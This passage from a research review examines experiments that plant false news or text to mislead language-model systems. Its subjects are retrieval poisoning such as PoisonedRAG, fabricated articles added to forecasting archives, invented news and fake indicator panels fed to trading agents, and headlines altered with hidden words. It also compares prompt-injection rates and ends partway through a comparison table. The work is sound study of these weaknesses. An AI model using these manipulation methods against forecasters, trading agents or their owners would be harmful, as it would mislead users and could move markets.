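Treating robustness as a virtue is a problem, because a model that ignored every argument, sound or not, would score 100%. Huang and colleagues trained their models to resist persuasion. On questions chosen for their difficulty, this raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness from 60% to 98.6% but barely changed that of Llama 3.3-70B. They checked for side effects by measuring whether the trained models still answered correctly before any argument began, which doesn't test whether GPT-4o-mini would now also reject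 a valid correction.

### Changed answers and lasting changes

These experiments differ in what the model is asked after the false text appears, and this affects what a changed answer means. Wan and colleagues compare two separate prompts, one with the evidence and one without. Yang and colleagues compare attacked and unattacked responses in much the same way. Both comparisons measure how the text changes an answer, but not how long the effect lasts.

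After every message, Huang and colleagues ask the model the original question again in a separate prompt that allows only "yes" or "no". They leave the question and answer out of the conversation so that they can't influence later turns. They don't rely on the model's replies in the conversation because it might politely disagree even though its answer has shifted, or agree when it hasn't. The checks show when an answer changes, although the persuasive messages are still in the context each time.

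Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, test whether a model's changed answer persists when the question is reworded. They had four models take turns trying to persuade one another of false facts, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. Even the most persuasive model struggled to succeed more than half the time. When they reworded the question, the success rate fell for every model, so at least some of the apparent conversions depended on the original wording. The models being persuaded also mostly kept giving correct answers about other people and places, so the false claim had not spread to related facts.

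In each of these designs, the false text is still in the context when the experimenter asks the question. Reading a text does not change a model's stored knowledge, so in a new session without the text, the model starts with the same knowledge it had before. The effect lasts only if something carries it over, such as a saved summary or later training on the same text. An experimenter could test this by letting a model save notes on a false article, deleting the article, and asking again the next day, with and without a published retraction. An analyst that rereads its own notes each morning might keep treating the chief executive as under arrest after the original post had disappeared.

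## Experiments on forecasting: false articles in a news archive

In the belief experiments, researchers gave each model the false text, but a forecasting system searches for its own sources. Forecasts can also be checked against what later happens, so experimenters can measure how much the false article reduced accuracy.

### From a question to a probability

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster whose design others have since copied. It starts from a yes-or-no question, such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket will lift off before 1 May 2023. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries, which the system sends to news services. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words and summarises those that pass. The forecasting model reads the summaries,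 writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. The system collects several forecasts and averages them, leaving out the extremes.

On 914 test questions, this forecaster had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people who answered the same questions online. The best model without search scored 0.208.

The AIA Forecaster (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) searches much more thoroughly, using several agents that work separately and each choose their next query after reading the results of the last. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches to settle them. A statistical correction then moves the final probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.108, about the same as the 0.111 scored by a panel of superforecasters (people with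 exceptional forecasting records).

Much of that skill came from the search. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, Alur and colleagues measured a forecasting error of 0.116 without search and 0.085 with it. An operator could keep out planted articles by switching the search off, but the system would then be much less useful.

### Earlier attacks on retrieval

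Researchers first tested the effect of planting false documents in a searchable archive on questions of fact. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write one false document per question and added these to collections of millions of passages. The deliberately false documents cut the systems' correct answers by 14% to 87%. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) chose the wrong answer in advance, for example "Tim Cook" as the chief executive of OpenAI. With five planted texts per question in a collection of 2.7 million, the system gave the chosen answer to 97% of one set of questions. The paper also separated two conditions for success, that the system retrieves the planted text and that the text leads the model to give the chosen answer.

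To mislead an AI analyst about who runs OpenAI, an attacker has to replace a name that appears in many genuine documents. No document states whether a company will fail next year, so an attacker who wants to influence that forecast only has to shift the predicted probability. Even a partial shift can be useful. Lu and Zhang point out that a shift of 0.2 would already help someone manipulating a market.

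A probability is also harder to judge wrong than a factual answer such as "Tim Cook", because a forecast of 0.7 for something that doesn't happen may have been sensible. An experimenter therefore needs many questions with known outcomes to show that an attack has made a forecaster worse.

### Small models and 500 questions

Lu and Zhang followed Halawi's design but used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. They took 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, two thirds of them originally from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they fixed a forecast date and let the system search only articles that a crawler had collected in the 60 days before that date. They used the crawler's dates because the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029.

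Two of the three forecasters use Qwen2.5-7B. The plain version reads up to ten articles, while the cautious version reads at most five and has instructions stressing that most such questions resolve "no" and that single-source reports deserve scepticism. The third forecaster, Hermes, uses a model from a different family. Qwen also wrote the false articles, each a news report of 350 to 500 words dated one to twenty days before the forecast.

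One false article moved 56% of the plain Qwen forecaster's "no" forecasts above 0.5. Three articles moved 70%, five moved 74% and ten moved 89%. In another test, Lu and Zhang used five articles that contradicted each forecaster's original forecasts, which reversed 69% of the plain version's forecasts and 73% of the cautious version's. They tested Hermes only with articles supporting "yes", and 76% of its "no" forecasts switched, even though a different model had written the articles.

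The placebo test used five articles at a time, so the 56% result for one false article has no exact baseline. But 56% is far above the 30% that moved with five placebo articles and the 12% that changed sides on a plain re-run.

The cautious version's stricter relevance test seems to have backfired, because it rejected a larger share of the genuine articles than of the false ones. On average, the cautious version kept five articles, of which 3.7 were false, while the plain version kept ten, of which 4.1 were false.

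### The Brier score on one question

One of the questions asked whether Tether, the company behind a widely used cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025. The plain Qwen forecaster gave this a probability of 0.15. After five false articles it gave 0.95. Tether did not become insolvent, so the outcome counts as 0 and the two scores are

$$(0.15-0)^2=0.0225\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0.95-0)^2=0.9025.$$

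The prediction market's price of 0.09 would have scored 0.0081. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, since 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. If Tether had failed, the original forecast would have scored 0.7225 and the forecast made under attack 0.0025.

The cautious Qwen forecaster's average score over all 500 questions rose from 0.184 to 0.372 when the articles opposed its original view. A user would have done better by answering 0.5 to every question. About a quarter of the increase was probably not caused by false claims, because placebo articles alone raised the score to 0.227.

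These were weak forecasters before anybody attacked them. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", so a person who answered 0.15 to everything would have scored

$$0.15\times(0.15-1)^2+0.85\times(0.15-0)^2\approx 0.127,$$

which beats all three. The plain Qwen forecaster scored 0.250 with the news and 0.159 without it. With the news its average forecast was 0.49, more than three times the actual rate. It seems to have treated coverage of a possibility as a sign that the possibility would come true. A forecaster with that habit is an easy target, and its results don't tell us much about a system as accurate as the AIA Forecaster.

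In the Tether case, one false article reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy, which comes close to stating the answer, so anyone who believed it should have given a probability near 0.95. The matching placebo article wasn't very neutral, since it described invented subpoenas and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in Tether's reserves. If many placebos were like this, subtracting their effect makes the attack look weaker than it was.

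### Position, publisher and number

The forecast changed more when a false article ranked near the top of the search results. When one ranked first, the plain Qwen forecast rose by 0.26 on average. When the highest-ranked one was between seventh and twentieth, the forecast rose by 0.08, and when the search returned none, it hardly rose. Lu and Zhang did not assign these positions, so position itself may account for only part of the difference. An article that ranks first probably also fits the question best, and the question may have had little genuine coverage.

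The claimed publisher made almost no difference. The same articles raised forecasts by 0.215 when attributed to a major news agency, 0.212 when attributed to an obscure site and 0.214 when attributed to one of the archive's most frequent outlets. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores who published an article. But it may never have received the publisher's name, because an earlier step reduces each article to bullet points, with no instruction to include the source. Wang and Saxena's trading agent, which reads the news text directly, did respond to a named source.

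The effect of the number of false articles is harder to interpret. A careful reader would discount five articles from one person, and the rise from 56% to 89% suggests that these models didn't fully do so. But extra articles also make the search more likely to find at least one, and they crowd out genuine news. Those two effects could produce the same rise even in a forecaster that treated every extra article as a copy of the first.

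### Stronger models

Zhang and Stadie tested five much more capable models (GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5) in eight systems. Five of the systems search once and make one forecast, a sixth repeats that process eight times and takes the median, and the last two are the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and Grok system. Stadie helped build the original AIA Forecaster. The questions covered 183 stock movements and 308 prediction-market events in sport, politics and economics.

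Their false articles were more restrained than the Tether story. Articles about stocks reported an invented event with no price or forecast, so the model had to work out which way the stock would move. Articles about prediction-market questions could quote invented sources but couldn't state the outcome. A person reviewed every article, and the researchers searched the web to make sure that nobody had reported the event.

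When Zhang and Stadie put one false article first among the five passages that a single-search system reads, 82% of opposing stock forecasts and 74% of opposing market forecasts changed sides. For comparison, 17% of opposing stock forecasts changed on a plain re-run, and 5% of market forecasts changed when the search had missed the article. The four models tested changed sides at almost the same rate on market questions, between 73% and 77%. On stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash changed sides about 75% of the time, and Grok 4.20 did so 97% of the time.

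The forecast still changed sides on 76% of the 83 questions where it was originally large enough to act on, so forecasts that started close to zero don't explain the result.

So the weakness that Lu and Zhang found isn't confined to small models. But nobody has yet tested small and large models on the same questions with the same articles, so it is unclear whether more capable models are any harder to mislead. On the market questions, the subject mattered more than the choice of model. False articles reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about politics and 83% about economics, but only 51% about sport.

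The standard instructions for stock forecasts warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable and told them to weigh it critically, but this didn't help much. A second model read the explanations for the single-search forecasts and judged that 95% relied on the invented event and only 6% questioned whether it was real.

Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models said yes to 98% of the false articles and also to 46% of the genuine passages. This gap means that the text of the fakes did differ from real news, with a total variation distance of at least 0.52. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, but a forecaster doesn't know that exactly one of its sources is false.

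### Was it the falsehood or the size of the news?

On the market questions, as on stocks, a genuine article in the same position changed far fewer decisions than a false one (17% compared with 52%). Zhang and Stadie conclude that the effect comes from the invented claim and not just from adding a new document, which seems right.

The experiment doesn't show that the models react more strongly to false news than to equally important true news. The genuine articles were ones that the system's search had passed over, while the false ones described events chosen to move the forecast. One false article announced a surprise $2.5 billion fine against Disney, and the rebuilt Grok system changed its forecast for the five-day return from a gain of 1.4% to a loss of 2.4%. News of a real fine that size should also lower the forecast, and would presumably have lowered it by about as much.

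For stocks, Zhang and Stadie also discarded any article that failed to move a separate screening model in the intended direction. The 82% rate therefore covers only articles that had already worked on one model. They did not apply this rule to the market questions, where the rate was 74%, so the selection probably didn't cause most of the effect.

### Two false articles that disagree

Zhang and Stadie gave the single-search systems two false articles about the same company, one favourable and one unfavourable, expecting the contradiction to make them cautious. Without any false article, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on. That share fell to 30% with one false article and 31% with two opposing ones. The systems' explanations usually mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 that a judge model read hedged about the direction.

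In one case, the articles reported an $18.5 billion supply deal between Texas Instruments and Apple and a $2.3 billion antitrust suit against Texas Instruments. The system predicted a 4.0% rise in the share price when the deal came first and a 6.5% fall when the suit came first. This example is extreme, since the average advantage of coming first was only about nine percentage points. Still, a user who saw only one of the forecasts would have had no reason to suspect the other.

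### What a thorough search finds

All those results assume that the model has read the false article. When Zhang and Stadie instead added it to the archive and left the systems to search, four of the five single-search designs found it in only 2% to 4% of runs on the stock questions. The fifth, a hybrid that also matches words and then re-ranks the results, found it in 15%. The systems with many agents found it nearly every time:

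| Questions | Hybrid single search: found / reversed | Rebuilt AIA Forecaster: found / reversed | Rebuilt Grok system: found / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sport | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economics | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

"Found" means the article reached at least one of the agents or runs. The stock row comes from a subset of 60 questions, so the hybrid's figure differs from 15%.

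Reading more widely can also help, because it dilutes the false article. When the rebuilt AIA Forecaster was certain to see the article, it reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it with three of the models, compared with 80% for a single search. With Grok 4.20 it reversed 96%, so the benefit disappeared.

In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But its forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so the flag usually had no effect. An operator could probably fix this flaw without a better model by letting the supervisor lower the weight of an event that only one source reports.

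### Where the two studies disagree

Zhang and Stadie's figures only partly support their claim to agree with Lu and Zhang's finding that more articles have more effect. Replacing one article with eight paraphrases of it raised the share of runs that found any of them from 21% to 28% and did not change the reversal rate. Using four articles that approached the same event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%. When Zhang and Stadie forced three such articles into the context instead of one, reversals stayed at 76%. Extra articles seem to matter mainly because they make the search more likely to find at least one. Lu and Zhang's articles also took different angles, so this may explain much of the rise they found.

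The two studies' accuracy results also differ. The Brier score of Lu and Zhang's cautious forecaster doubled, while Zhang and Stadie's forecasters picked the right direction for a stock 48% of the time before the attack and 52% after it. This is largely because the studies chose the attacker's side differently. Lu and Zhang pushed against the forecaster's original view, while Zhang and Stadie fixed a direction in advance that turned out to be right about half the time. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when that direction was wrong and rose from 46% to 86% when it was right. An operator who watched only average accuracy would see nothing unusual, even though the forecasts now mostly followed the attacker's guess.

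Lu and Zhang's search found 84% of the planted articles among 17.4 million, while Zhang and Stadie's search, using the same general method, found 2% among about 3,000 passages. Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Lu and Zhang ran six queries per question and kept the top twenty results, while Zhang and Stadie kept five. Lu and Zhang also asked about subjects such as who would win a poker championship, on which there may be little other news. Zhang and Stadie's stock archives held two weeks of financial news, with many passages about the same companies.

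### Would it work outside the archive?

Neither team published a false article on the web. Lu and Zhang added theirs directly to the data behind the search results, skipping the stage where a crawler might miss a page or collect it too late. Zhang and Stadie decided against a live test because it would have required planting false financial news. Their figure of about 90% comes from a thorough search of a few thousand passages. The real AIA Forecaster searches the web and a collection that Alur and colleagues describe as high-quality news. A page on an unknown site might rank far lower in those searches or be absent.

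In both archives, genuine articles competed with false ones for places in the search results and sometimes kept them out. Zhang and Stadie included a small group of questions about whether a price would be above some level on a given date. The archive was full of real price reports, and the search found the false article in only 5% of runs. When Zhang and Stadie forced the article into the context, it reversed 88% of opposing forecasts.

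Studies of factual questions show that false texts succeed less often when they compete directly with correct ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added passages containing the correct answers to the collection being searched. The success rate of one version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, partly because the search selected fewer of the false texts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. By contrast, one false passage in five was enough to reverse most forecasts, and a likely reason is that the other four, though genuine, contained nothing about the invented event.

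In reality, somebody would often contradict a false report. If a news site reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, Tether would deny it, probably within hours, and other outlets would report the denial. A frozen archive contains no such reply. Some of Lu and Zhang's false articles were dated almost three weeks before the forecast. By then, the lack of any follow-up would have been strong evidence against a bankruptcy.

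The experiments are therefore most informative about the first hours after a false report, and about subjects so obscure that nobody corrects the report. Zhang and Stadie found a weaker effect on longer forecasts, with the same articles reversing 72% of opposing seven-day stock forecasts and 54% of thirty-day ones, but they changed only the period the question covered. Neither pair of researchers added a company's denial to the archive and asked again. That experiment would be fairly cheap and would show how long a false report can keep influencing a forecast.

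## Experiments on trading: agents that act on false news

A forecast makes or loses money only if someone acts on it. A trading agent places orders itself, so an experimenter can count how often a false story changes an order and use historical prices to calculate what the change would have cost.

Wang and Saxena built a simple agent for this purpose, with about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024. They instructed the model to act as a disciplined trader who follows trends, leaning towards buying when a share price is above its recent averages and towards selling when it is below them. The model receives the news, the day's prices, its current position and cash, and some standard indicators calculated from past prices.

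The researchers tested the agent on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Netflix and Exxon Mobil. For each stock, they recorded the agent's order without any planted text, then added a false item to the news and asked again. They counted any changed order as a success for the attacker. In 95% of the successes, the agent changed its action, for example from "hold" to "sell", rather than only the number of shares.

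The study's total of about 10,000 decisions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because this agent nearly always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating each test ten times adds little. The main comparison uses 25 false items and 15 stocks on one trading day, or 375 combinations. For three of the stocks, the success rate was exactly 40%, as it would be if ten of the items worked every time and the other fifteen never did.

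### False stories and planted instructions

On average, false information changed 62% of the orders and planted instructions changed 14%:

| Planted text | Orders changed |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| A panel of invented market indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A few selected pieces of evidence | 53% |
| A claim that opinion about the stock has shifted | 51% |
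| Instructions to the model (average of four kinds) | 14% |

Wang and Saxena conclude that a model can do well on tests of prompt injection and still be unsafe as a trader. Their result supports this conclusion, but the size of the gap depends on which texts they compared. They tailored the false stories to financial markets. The instructions were simpler, and a quarter of them tried to misuse software tools that this agent did not have. Without that quarter, the average for instructions is 16%. Leaving out the selected evidence, which also contains an instruction, only raises the average for false information to 64%. An attacker who revised the instructions after each failure might do much better.

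Two stories changed the order for every stock in every run. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other reported that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Wang and Saxena also surrounded a false item with up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed the order every time for the three stocks they tried. But the extra headlines were general economic news, repeated from a pool of twelve that they had made up, and none gave the agent a reason to doubt the story.

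A second test used 22 false events, such as takeovers and regulatory decisions. Success rates ranged from 87% for a rumour about export controls to 22% for a report of disappointing earnings. Good news worked better than bad. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of orders, and a rumour of a friendly takeover changed 78%, compared with 40% for a report that the government had blocked a takeover. Wang and Saxena attribute this difference to the agent usually having no shares and no plan to buy any. Good news could prompt it to buy, while bad news often left it doing nothing, as before.

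When an order changed, it usually changed in the direction the story suggested. In 87% of the successes, the agent bought on good news or sold on bad news. In most of the rest, it cancelled a planned purchase after bad news.

### What the agent was about to do

The success rate varied more by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, than by kind of false information. The differences between stocks depended partly on what the agent had planned to do. False information changed 68% of its orders for the ten stocks it had planned not to trade, and 48% for the five it had planned to buy.

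The difference was largest for the invented indicators, which changed 91% of "hold" orders and 12% of "buy" orders. Wang and Saxena suggest that a fake panel can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators already support. Much of the gap may have a simpler cause, because they describe the fake panels as optimistic readings, which favor buying. An agent that already planned to buy could follow the panel without changing its order, so the 12% doesn't show that the agent recognized the panel as fake.

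The agent owned none of the stocks in the main test, which also affects how to interpret the arrest result. For stocks the agent had planned to hold, the story presumably made it order a sale of shares it did not own. Wang and Saxena treat such an order as a short sale, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. But the agent's instructions mention selling only to close an existing position. The order would have no effect in an account that does not allow short sales, whereas cancelling a planned purchase, as the agent did for the other five stocks, would have an effect in any account.

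In a separate test, Wang and Saxena gave the agent some shares to start with, and none of the false stories changed its order. They do not call this resistance, because the agent had already decided to sell and bad news could only confirm that decision. The most obvious danger, that an owner sells its shares after reading about an arrest, is therefore largely untested for this agent.

The rates for individual stocks also come from a single day. On another date, the agent planned to buy Amazon and Tesla instead of holding. Amazon's 87% may therefore reflect the agent's plan on the day tested more than anything about Amazon.

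One line in the agent's instructions strongly affected how often false stories changed its orders. Across five stocks, they changed 70% of orders with an aggressive setting, 55% with a medium setting and 28% with a conservative one. The conservative agent never changed its order for the three stocks it had planned to hold, but it changed 70% of its orders for the two it had planned to buy. A setting that makes an agent slower to act on false news should also make it slower to act on true news, but Wang and Saxena did not test this.

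### One claim in several wordings

Wang and Saxena changed one feature at a time in five false news items to find out which features mattered. The report of the arrest changed the order in every run, but it never did when they removed either the words that gave it a source or the words that made it sound urgent. Describing a report as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60% to 80%, while the report's length made little difference.

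The drop from 100% to 0% comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording, though the abstract presents it as a finding about false facts in general. The experiment had 175 runs in total, and each of the five items had a different stock. Because the agent tends to repeat itself, five identical results are not much better evidence than one.

Wang and Saxena also say that the claim itself stayed the same, which is only partly true. One of the phrases they count as a source mentions a trading halt, which is a second piece of bad news. Without "this morning", the arrest could have happened last year, which would be no reason to sell today because the share price would already reflect it. A careful human trader might well hesitate over the edited versions too.

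The size of the drop is also a poor measure of how much the phrases mattered, because the agent chooses among only three actions. If the full story was barely strong enough to make it sell, a slightly weaker version would lead it to hold, and an agent whose choices rarely vary would hold in all five runs. Asking the agent how likely the arrest was would have shown whether its belief had fallen a lot or a little.

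This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Lu and Zhang's finding that the claimed publisher hardly affected forecasts. Lu and Zhang swapped the publisher's name, which their forecaster may never have seen, and left in any officials or documents that the article cited, whereas Wang and Saxena removed the officials from the text. Wang and Saxena instead infer that trading agents weigh source cues that forecasters ignore.

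The belief experiments gave no simple rule about credibility cues either. A cleaner experiment would give one model three versions of the same dated story, with no source, an obscure source and a famous source. For each version, it would record the model's belief that the story is true and the trading order it places.

### Larger models and a warning label

Wang and Saxena gave five of their strongest false items to two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs for each combination. On average, GPT-4o changed 44% of its orders and GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed 45%:

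| Model | False facts | Shift in opinion | Invented indicators | Invented agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The two larger models have almost the same average for different reasons. GPT-4o nearly always acted on false facts but ignored the invented indicators, probably because it could compare them with the real ones in its prompt. GPT-5 acted on fewer than half of the false facts and on most of the invented indicators. False facts count double in these averages because they made up two of the five items. If all four kinds of item counted equally, the averages would be about 32% for GPT-4o and 46% for GPT-5.

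Wang and Saxena's conclusion that reasoning is no defence is too strong for false facts, the kind of false news they consider most serious. GPT-5 acted on false facts less than half as often as GPT-4o. It never did so for the two stocks in which it had no position. For the other three, which Wang and Saxena describe it as already owning, it changed its order in 33% to 100% of runs.

Some of GPT-5's changes may also be due to chance. Users cannot turn down the randomness in its answers, so Wang and Saxena took the majority of three runs as its normal order. They don't report how often it departs from that order when nobody has planted anything.

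In most of the study, Wang and Saxena marked the planted item as adversarial. They consider this a conservative choice because a cautious model can discount flagged text. To measure the marker's effect, they used 12 strong stories and three stocks to compare the marked version with an unmarked one placed at the top of the news like an ordinary headline.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its orders when the false story carried the marker and 46% when it did not. An attacker would not mark a false story, so the 46% figure is the one that matters to an operator. Without the marker, the rate rose from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stayed at 70% for GPT-4.1-mini. The unmarked story also appeared at the beginning of the news instead of the end, so the marker may not explain the whole difference. In both forecasting studies, false articles had more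 influence when they were near the top.

The rates *with* the marker are in one way more worrying. Acting on a plausible report of an arrest may be a sensible bet, but it is hard to defend acting on a report labelled as adversarial, assuming the label was clear. GPT-4.1-mini acted on the labelled report in 70% of runs.

### What the test leaves out

Most of these results come from cheap models. Wang and Saxena argue that such models are the realistic choice, because news loses its value within minutes and private investors want each decision to cost almost nothing. But their agent decides once a day from daily prices, so it would have hours to look for a second report. Robinhood's customers can also connect Claude, so there is no reason to assume they all use the cheapest model.

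The strongest model in the study, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The newer models that Zhang and Stadie tested still reversed most of their opposing forecasts after reading one false article, so this weakness is less likely to be limited to old or cheap models. However, changing a forecast doesn't always change the order. Trials of defences show that systems that divide the work among several models can also give very different results.

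Wang and Saxena did not use a placebo article, but another of their tests partly substitutes for one. When they gave the agent a false story about a different company, it changed only 7% of its orders. Most of those changes were for Nvidia, whose prospects might reasonably depend on news about Apple, Amazon or Tesla. The rate was zero for four of the six target companies. Extra text alone therefore seems unlikely to have produced the 62%.

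As in the MisBelief tests, there is no comparison with true news, so the results don't show whether an agent fails to recognise fakes or overreacts to any dramatic story, true or false.

Finally, as in the forecasting experiments, nothing contradicts the false stories. Wang and Saxena call adding a genuine report that contradicts the false one "the stronger test" and leave it to future work, though they could run it with their existing agent.

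### What the changed orders cost

To measure the effect on the owner's money, Wang and Saxena ran the agent day by day through two months of real prices for six stocks. It started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false item made very little difference. On average, agents that received one finished slightly ahead of those that received none, by $30 after good news and $125 after bad news.

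Repeated false news had larger effects. Accounts that kept receiving false good news finished $1,309 ahead on average, with a median of $746. One stock, Micron, raised the average with a gain of $4,904. Accounts that kept receiving false bad news finished $309 behind.

The agents that were fed false good news made money because the attacker had pushed them into buying while prices were rising. A changed order costs the owner money only if the original order would have done better. An attacker who can publish false news usually has no special knowledge of where the price will go next. If the agent's own choices are also not much better than chance, a forced trade will help the owner about as often as it hurts.

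The owner loses control over risk. Each piece of false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. The account's largest drop from an earlier peak grew by nearly 8 percentage points on average. An owner who had chosen a cautious strategy would have reason to object even if the account ended with a profit.

Because the simulation uses historical prices, which did not react to the invented stories, it also leaves out the most direct way to lose money on a hoax. If a real hoax fooled other traders too, the agent might sell only after the price had fallen, then miss the recovery after the company's denial.

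The attacker could profit from that fall by betting on it in advance, but this takes capital, which Wang and Saxena assume their attacker does not have. They estimate the profit at around $10 for each agent that reads the story, so earning $10,000 would take about a thousand agents. They do not know how many agents read the same sources. Although their paper's title mentions "Real Crashes", they did not simulate how the agents' orders would affect prices, and they leave open how many agents a crash would need.

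### Altered headlines

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) uses lost returns as its main measure. The attacker, who could be a rogue editor, needs more access than someone who can only post, because he alters genuine headlines before a trading system reads them. The altered headlines look normal to people. One kind of alteration prevents software from recognising the company's name, so the system overlooks the story. The other adds negative words that a model reads but people do not see.

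Rizvani and colleagues' system combines a price forecast with a score for how positive the headlines are. The score comes from FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, the system traded ten large US stocks and gained 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used prices alone. The researchers then altered one stock's headlines on one day and reran the whole simulation, repeating this for every stock and every day on which it had news.

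The abstract reports a loss of up to 17.7 percentage points of annual return, but this figure refers to the return over the full 14 months and is the worst result among thousands of runs. The average loss was 3.7 points when the system failed to recognise the name and 3.2 points when it read the hidden words. The worst result came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia's headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points.

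Even the average losses are surprisingly large. Reading the news added about 11 points over the whole period, so it is hard to see how one stock's headlines on one day could account for a third of that. More likely, almost any disturbance changes many later trades, and the undisturbed run happened to be lucky. Rizvani and colleagues could check this by adding or deleting a harmless headline. If the system also lost 3 points then, the attacker's choice of words would have had little to do with the loss.

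Attacked runs still gained more than 15% on average, and Rizvani and colleagues point out that an owner who sees a profit has no reason to suspect an attack. The owner can't know what the account would have earned with the original headlines.

They also replaced FinBERT with nine other models. With OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that usually recognised the altered names, the attack moved the final return by 0.5 points on average, counting gains and losses alike. The figure was 2.0 points for GPT-5 and 4.5 for FinBERT. (For all nine replacements, the share of days affected equals the model's loss of accuracy in recognising names, to a tenth of a point. Separate simulations would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the two sets of figures may not be independent.)

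How easily an outsider could make these changes depends on who supplies the headlines. In a survey of 27 people in financial technology, 16 said data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news for trading models. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely. An operator can look for hidden alterations by comparing the text a model receives with the text a person sees, but this check would not catch a plainly worded lie.

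### Weeks of false news

An agent that reads false news every day might drift further from its original strategy than one that reads a single false story. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023. The program changed small details in genuine articles, such as a figure or a stated cause. It kept the versions that were close to the original and hard to detect, and over time it favoured the kinds of change that had worked before. It also wrote a bias, such as overconfidence, into the agent's instructions, which someone who can only publish text could not do.

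The agent's decision differed from its undisturbed one in 16 of 60 cases (26.67%). Without the added bias, the figure was 14 of 60, so the altered news seems to have caused most of the changes. Some of the 16 may be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues do not report how often two undisturbed runs would differ. Their agent also remembers earlier days, so one changed decision can lead to others later. When they gave it a summary of how prices had behaved in similar periods, the number of changed decisions fell to 11.

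Here too, changing the agent's decisions did not always reduce its returns. The agent gained 23.5% when undisturbed and 22.3% under attack. Liu and colleagues also tried three other ways of producing misleading news, which changed between 9 and 13 decisions. In those runs, the agent gained between 40% and 53%, considerably more than it did when undisturbed.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) report returns but no success rate. They gave agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 Nasdaq-100 stocks during one October. One agent, which chose which tools to use, gained 7.8% without news and 11.6% with genuine news. When invented crises and breakthroughs replaced the genuine stories about some companies, it gained 5.3%, about $316 less than with genuine news.

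It is hard to say how much of that is luck, because Yan and colleagues report one result for each condition. Genuine news also made the agent's returns more than twice as volatile, so another run might have ended quite differently.

The paper describes a second agent, which followed fixed steps, as more robust because it gained 5.8% with false news. But the paper doesn't report a run of that agent with genuine news. In the paper's other tests, the agent gained only about 1% when nobody interfered with it, so one could as easily conclude that the false news helped.

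Most of the other attacks in *TradeTrap* require control of the agent's tools, instructions or records. In one, Yan and colleagues falsified two agents' records of their holdings. The first agent's record always showed that it owned none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more, and its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8%. The second agent's record always showed that it owned some, so it kept selling. It lost 61% by building up a large short position while prices rose. Someone who only publishes false news can't alter these records, so the results are weak evidence of what such an attacker could do.

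### Agents that set prices

Software can also use market reports to set prices. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) considers a market in which a few competing firms each let a language model choose their price in every round. Each model reads recent prices, its own firm's profits and other market information. One firm can edit some of the information that a rival's model reads, but it can't give that model instructions or change the actual state of the market.

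According to Wang and Saxena's summary, the agents' prices shift when the attacker changes the format of the numbers, the order of the competitors or the commentary, even though the values stay the same. Reordering the competitors introduces no false statement, so fact-checking would not catch it. However, this attacker can edit the target's input directly, while a person who publishes articles has much less control over how a system arranges them.

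### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the results of the trading studies and ask which attack is strongest:

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the study measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Adds one false item to the news | Orders that differ from the original | 62% |
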